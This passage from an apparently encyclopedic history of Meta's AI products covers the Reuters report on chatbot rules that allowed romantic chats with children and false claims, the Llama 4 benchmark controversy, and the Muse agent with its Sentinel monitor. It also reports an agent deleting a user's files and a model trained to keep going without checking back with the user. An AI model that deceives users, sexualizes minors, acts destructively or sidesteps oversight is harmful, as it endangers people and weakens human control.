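Reuters had also obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot replies to treat as acceptable in training. It permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. It did not require chatbots to give accurate information, and it did not restrict them from claiming to be human. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report, said that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist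 had approved the rules.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, confirmed the document's authenticity. He said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He added that Meta's policies banned sexualized role play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. The passages seem unlikely to have been a simple slip, since several departments had approved the document. They do not show how often chatbots had such conversations with children, but The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with teenagers.

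The evidence for why these rules existed is weaker. Two people told Horwitz that in 2024 Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this. Alison Lee, who left the Responsible AI team shortly before Meta dissolved it, argued that companies blur the line between chatbots and human relationships because emotional attachment keeps people using a product. Her argument fits Meta's advertising business, but it is an inference about motive. There is also no direct evidence that breaking up her team led to the rules.

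The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta later changed its chatbots so they would avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. According to Horwitz, Meta kept the rules that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults.

In September 2025 Markey wrote to Zuckerberg again. He requested a copy of the standards and asked who had approved them and whether Meta's red teams had used them. He also asked whether Meta had studied how chatbots affect young people, a question he said the company had ignored in 2023. Meta had restricted what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers, but Markey repeated his original request that nobody under 18 have access to them.

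## Meta AI across the apps and the end of the GenAI group, 2024 to 2026

While the celebrity characters failed to attract an audience, Meta put its general assistant into nearly every app it owns. In May 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. But the GenAI group's models had fallen behind those of its rivals, and Meta split the group in two that month. A month later it moved both halves into Meta Superintelligence Labs.

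### Where Meta put the assistant

In December 2023 Meta opened the assistant and the characters to anyone in the United States and began testing more than 20 other uses of generative AI. Meta's *What's New Across Our AI Experiences* (2023) lists several for group chats. A friend could press on a picture Meta AI had made, type a change and get a new version. People planning a trip to Tokyo could ask for Reels of the sights. Outside chats, the same language model suggested comments on posts, supplied search results and polished product descriptions in shops. So from the start, Meta used the name "Meta AI" both for the assistant people talked to and for software running in the background.

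Meta made the assistant much more prominent on 18 April 2024, when it released Llama 3. The GenAI group had trained this model on more than 15 trillion tokens, over seven times as many as it used for Llama 2. Meta switched the assistant to Llama 3 and added it to the search bars of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Until then, people had to start an AI chat or type "@MetaAI" to use the assistant, but now they saw an invitation to ask it a question even when searching for a friend's profile. Meta also opened a website, meta.ai, and launched the assistant in English in more than a dozen countries outside the United States.

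Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses had offered Meta AI by voice since autumn 2023. In December that year, Meta began letting some American owners ask about what was in the camera's view, for instance by requesting a caption for a photo from a hike. It extended the feature to owners across the United States and Canada in April 2024.

Meta postponed the assistant's European launch after the Irish Data Protection Commission, which oversees the company's handling of personal data in the European Union, asked it in June 2024 to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta argued that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product. In March 2025 it launched Meta AI in 41 European countries, with text chat only and a model that had not been trained on EU users' data. The lack of that data may have made the assistant worse, as Meta had argued.

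Meta released a separate Meta AI app on 29 April 2025. It replaced the app for managing the smart glasses and included a feed where people could publish their conversations. Within weeks, journalists found users posting medical and legal questions there, apparently without realizing that strangers could read them. Meta replied that chats stayed private unless users took several steps to share them.

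### What a billion monthly users measures

Zuckerberg and Susan Li announced the assistant's growth in posts, on results calls and at the 2025 shareholder meeting.

| Date | Monthly users of Meta AI |
| --- | --- |
| August 2024 | More than 400 million |
| October 2024 | More than 500 million |
| January 2025 | About 700 million |
| April 2025 | Almost 1 billion |
| May 2025 | 1 billion |
| October 2025 | More than 1 billion |

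The October 2025 figure comes from that month's results call, which TipRanks summarized. On the same call Zuckerberg said that 3.5 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps every day.

A monthly count includes anyone who used the assistant at least once. That use may be less deliberate than with a product people have to seek out, because Meta AI sits in search bars that billions of people already use, and a person can reach it by tapping a suggested question or by accident. Meta announced the totals without saying what someone had to do to be counted, or whether background features were included. Its one early weekly figure, 185 million in August 2024, was less than half of the monthly total.

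Independent evidence of deliberate use comes mainly from the separate app. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that people downloaded it 6.5 million times in roughly its first six weeks. Another firm, Similarweb, put its daily users at about 775,000 in September 2025 and 2.7 million in mid-October, after Meta added a feed of AI-generated videos called Vibes. That increase probably reflects interest in the videos more than in the assistant. These estimates also exclude everyone who deliberately opens Meta AI inside WhatsApp, which Zuckerberg has said is where people use it most. The number of people who would choose Meta AI if it were not built into apps they already use could be anywhere from a few million to a billion, and the published figures do not narrow that range much.

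### Two objections

Many people did not want the assistant in their apps but could not remove it. In April 2025 WhatsApp told the BBC that the feature was "entirely optional", meaning that people did not have to use it, and compared it to other permanent parts of the app, such as channels. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether Meta had abused its dominant position by adding the assistant to WhatsApp without users asking for it. Meta replied that free access gave millions of Italians the choice to use AI in a place they already knew.

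Meta's reply addresses whether anyone is forced to chat with the assistant. The Italian authority was concerned about competition, because Meta can present its chatbot to every WhatsApp user at once, while rivals have to persuade people to install theirs. The user figures support that concern, since Meta AI reached a billion people with a model that few experts ranked among the best.

The other objection concerned advertising. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AIs to choose which posts and ads to show them. Someone who chatted about hiking might then see ads for boots. Users of the assistant could not opt out, although the change did not at first apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Privacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop the plan.

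Meta replied that it already personalized its apps using what people liked and followed, that its existing ad controls would still work, and that it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to target ads. But people tell a chatbot things they would not reveal by liking a post, which makes the conversations more sensitive and more valuable to advertisers. The change also gave Meta a way to earn money from an assistant it had offered free for two years.

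### Bringing research closer, January 2024

On 18 January 2024, Zuckerberg made his first large change to the 2023 structure by moving FAIR out of Reality Labs and into the part of the company that held the GenAI group, so that both reported to Chris Cox. He also announced that Meta's long-term goal was general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can.

The move was meant to shorten the path from research to products, although FAIR and the GenAI group remained separate. Zuckerberg had come to think that a good assistant would need to reason, plan and remember, and these were still research problems. Once language models were the priority, there was little reason to keep FAIR in a division that made headsets.

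For about a year, the arrangement seemed to work. In July 2024, the GenAI group released a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that came close to the best closed models on many benchmarks. Meta let others download its weights, as it had with the smaller versions.

### Llama 4

The group released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Each of its models was a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts to process each token. Maverick, the larger of the two models released that day, had about 400 billion parameters but used only 17 billion at a time. Its replies therefore cost much less to generate than those of an ordinary network of the same size, which suited Meta because it offered the assistant for free. Meta also announced Behemoth, a model with about 2 trillion parameters that was still in training.

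Maverick first appeared in second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Researchers soon noticed that Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the model people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Rumors also circulated that the group had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Al-Dahle denied this and blamed uneven results on outside services that had not yet set the models up properly. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had left Meta and started his own company, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had not run the Llama 4 project and was not a neutral witness. Both men could be right, because choosing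 the model that scores best on each benchmark does not require training on benchmark questions.

Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the reaction to the Llama family as "middling" among users and on independent rankings. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek all had models that worked through a problem step by step before answering, but Llama 4 had no such version at launch. Meta postponed Behemoth in May and never released it. Eleven of the 14 researchers credited on the first LLaMA paper had also left the company.

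### The end of the GenAI group

On 27 May 2025, Cox told staff that Meta was splitting the GenAI group, which Zuckerberg had announced 27 months earlier, into two teams. Connor Hayes would run an AI products team, responsible for the assistant, AI Studio and the AI features in the apps. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would jointly lead AGI Foundations, which would build the Llama models. FAIR stayed separate.

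Cox wanted each team to have clearer ownership of its work and depend less on the others. An assistant needs small improvements every few weeks, while a new foundation model takes many months and can fail late, as Behemoth had. A manager in charge of both has to keep moving people between them. But the split did not address the quality of the models, and Zuckerberg was already planning a more drastic change.

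In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff that FAIR, the model and product teams and a new laboratory would form Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang became chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, took charge of AI products. Zuckerberg named 11 recruits from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He had approached many of the candidates himself, and The New York Times reported that some offers reached $100 million.

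In 2022 Meta had been short of chips, but Zuckerberg was now acting as though it was short of talent and leadership. LeCun's account supports this reading. He told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and had sidelined the whole GenAI organization. The choice of Wang is harder to explain this way, because he had built a data business and had never led the training of a leading model.

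The new division soon had overlapping teams, with recruits working on models alongside the people who had made Llama. In August 2025 Wang broke up AGI Foundations and organized the labs into four parts:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, trains the large models.
- FAIR does longer-term research and supplies ideas for TBD Lab's training runs.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, turns the models into consumer products.
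- MSL Infra builds the computing systems that the other three use.

This put research, models and products back under a single chain of command, which the GenAI group had never fully had. Al-Dahle lost his unit and moved to unspecified strategic projects within the labs. In January 2026 he left to become chief technology officer of Airbnb.

Wang kept changing the organization, cutting about 600 jobs in October 2025 because he thought a smaller staff would make decisions faster. The cuts spared TBD Lab and left about 3,000 people. On the October 2025 call, Zuckerberg said he was focused on making Meta "the leading frontier AI lab" (Meta, 2025), though the new labs had yet to release a major model. LeCun announced his departure in November. Fortune (2026) reported that staff felt "whiplashed" by the rebuilding, and that in March 2026 Zuckerberg created an Applied AI unit whose engineers helped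 with data collection that some of them found mind-numbing.

### Muse Spark

Meta's labs released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the labs had completely rebuilt their AI systems over nine months and deliberately made this first model small and fast. The model was immediately available in the Meta AI app and website, where people could choose a mode that answered at once or one that reasoned first. For a complicated request, the assistant could start several subagents, copies that each handled one part of the job. For a family trip to Florida, one might draft the itinerary while another compared Orlando with the Keys.

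Muse Spark, unlike Llama, was also closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier open-source strategy. The pivot was partial, because Meta released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August and an open-weight version of Muse Spark in October.

In May Meta began bringing the new model to the assistant in its other apps and on the smart glasses. The upgrade seems to have increased use. MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) credits it with double-digit gains in engagement, and Meta (2026) reported in July that 60 per cent more people were using the assistant each day than before the rebuild. The daily figure is better evidence than the monthly totals because accidental use inflates it less. However, Meta gave no starting number, and the model's share of the increase is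 unknown because Meta also redesigned the app and added new ways to reach the assistant during the same months.

### The Muse agent

On 8 September 2026 Meta launched a second assistant, a personal agent also called Muse. Meta AI mostly answers questions, while Muse carries out tasks such as booking travel or negotiating a bill, and keeps working on them after the user closes the app. Users talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp.

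Each person's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's data centers. The machine has its own browser and keeps the person's data separate from everyone else's. If someone asks Muse to buy a gift, it searches the web and fills in the order form. A separate agent called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet, and can allow it, block it or ask the person. For the payment, a service from Stripe creates a card number that works only once, so neither Muse nor the shop sees the real one. Afterwards the person can read a record of everything Muse did. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) adds that people can, for example, let the agent read their email but not send any.

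These checks matter because an agent's mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a different agent deleted files belonging to Summer Yue, a Meta employee, after she gave it access to her email. People start agreeing without reading when they are asked for approval too often, so Meta asks for it only for more sensitive actions and lets Muse go ahead with lower-risk ones the person has already authorized.

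In October Meta added Muse Wonder, its most advanced model, for people who pay for the agent. MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026) quotes Wang saying that the labs trained it to try other approaches when it meets an obstacle "instead of stalling and then checking back in with the user". That makes the agent more useful but also makes users more dependent on Sentinel to catch a bad approach.

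Muse is free for ordinary use. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists the two subscriptions, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100. The agent has no ads, and Meta has promised not to share its conversations with the company's ad systems, the reverse of its policy for Meta AI. People would be unlikely to give an agent their email and passwords if they expected to see ads based on them. Meta can still use their requests to train its models unless they opt out. It also promised a version by the end of 2026 whose data the company could not read.

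Muse's early user counts depend heavily on how a user is defined. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that more than 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. On 21 October, Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Veiga (2026) in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Because the figures come from different dates, they cannot be used to calculate the share of accounts that were active. All these people chose to sign up for Muse, but the same cannot be said of Meta AI's billion users.

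### The aims of 2023 and 2026

In 2023 Zuckerberg wanted many AI personas instead of a single superintelligence for everyone, and he still held that view in 2026. That July he told investors that Meta wanted to distribute superintelligence widely instead of centralizing it, and in an August essay he imagined an all-knowing agent for every person, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reported.

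His idea of how people would get different AIs has changed. Meta designed the 2023 characters itself, but Muse users name their agent, make its avatar and decide how it should communicate. The agent becomes personal mainly by remembering what the user tells it. In December 2023, Meta had tested long-term memory in Billie and several other characters, intending it to deepen conversations. Muse uses memory to carry out tasks, such as recalling a friend's dietary restrictions before sending out dinner invitations.

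The business plan has also changed. Meta AI followed Zuckerberg's 2023 plan to find a huge audience before working on revenue, whereas Muse had paid tiers from its first day. Zuckerberg now expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026).

Wang calls Muse an early step toward "personal superintelligence". In November 2026 he also warned that superintelligence could disempower humanity or cause its extinction, and said it was hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are. Meta designed Sentinel and the approval requests for an agent that might send the wrong email, and has not explained how a person would direct a far more capable system.
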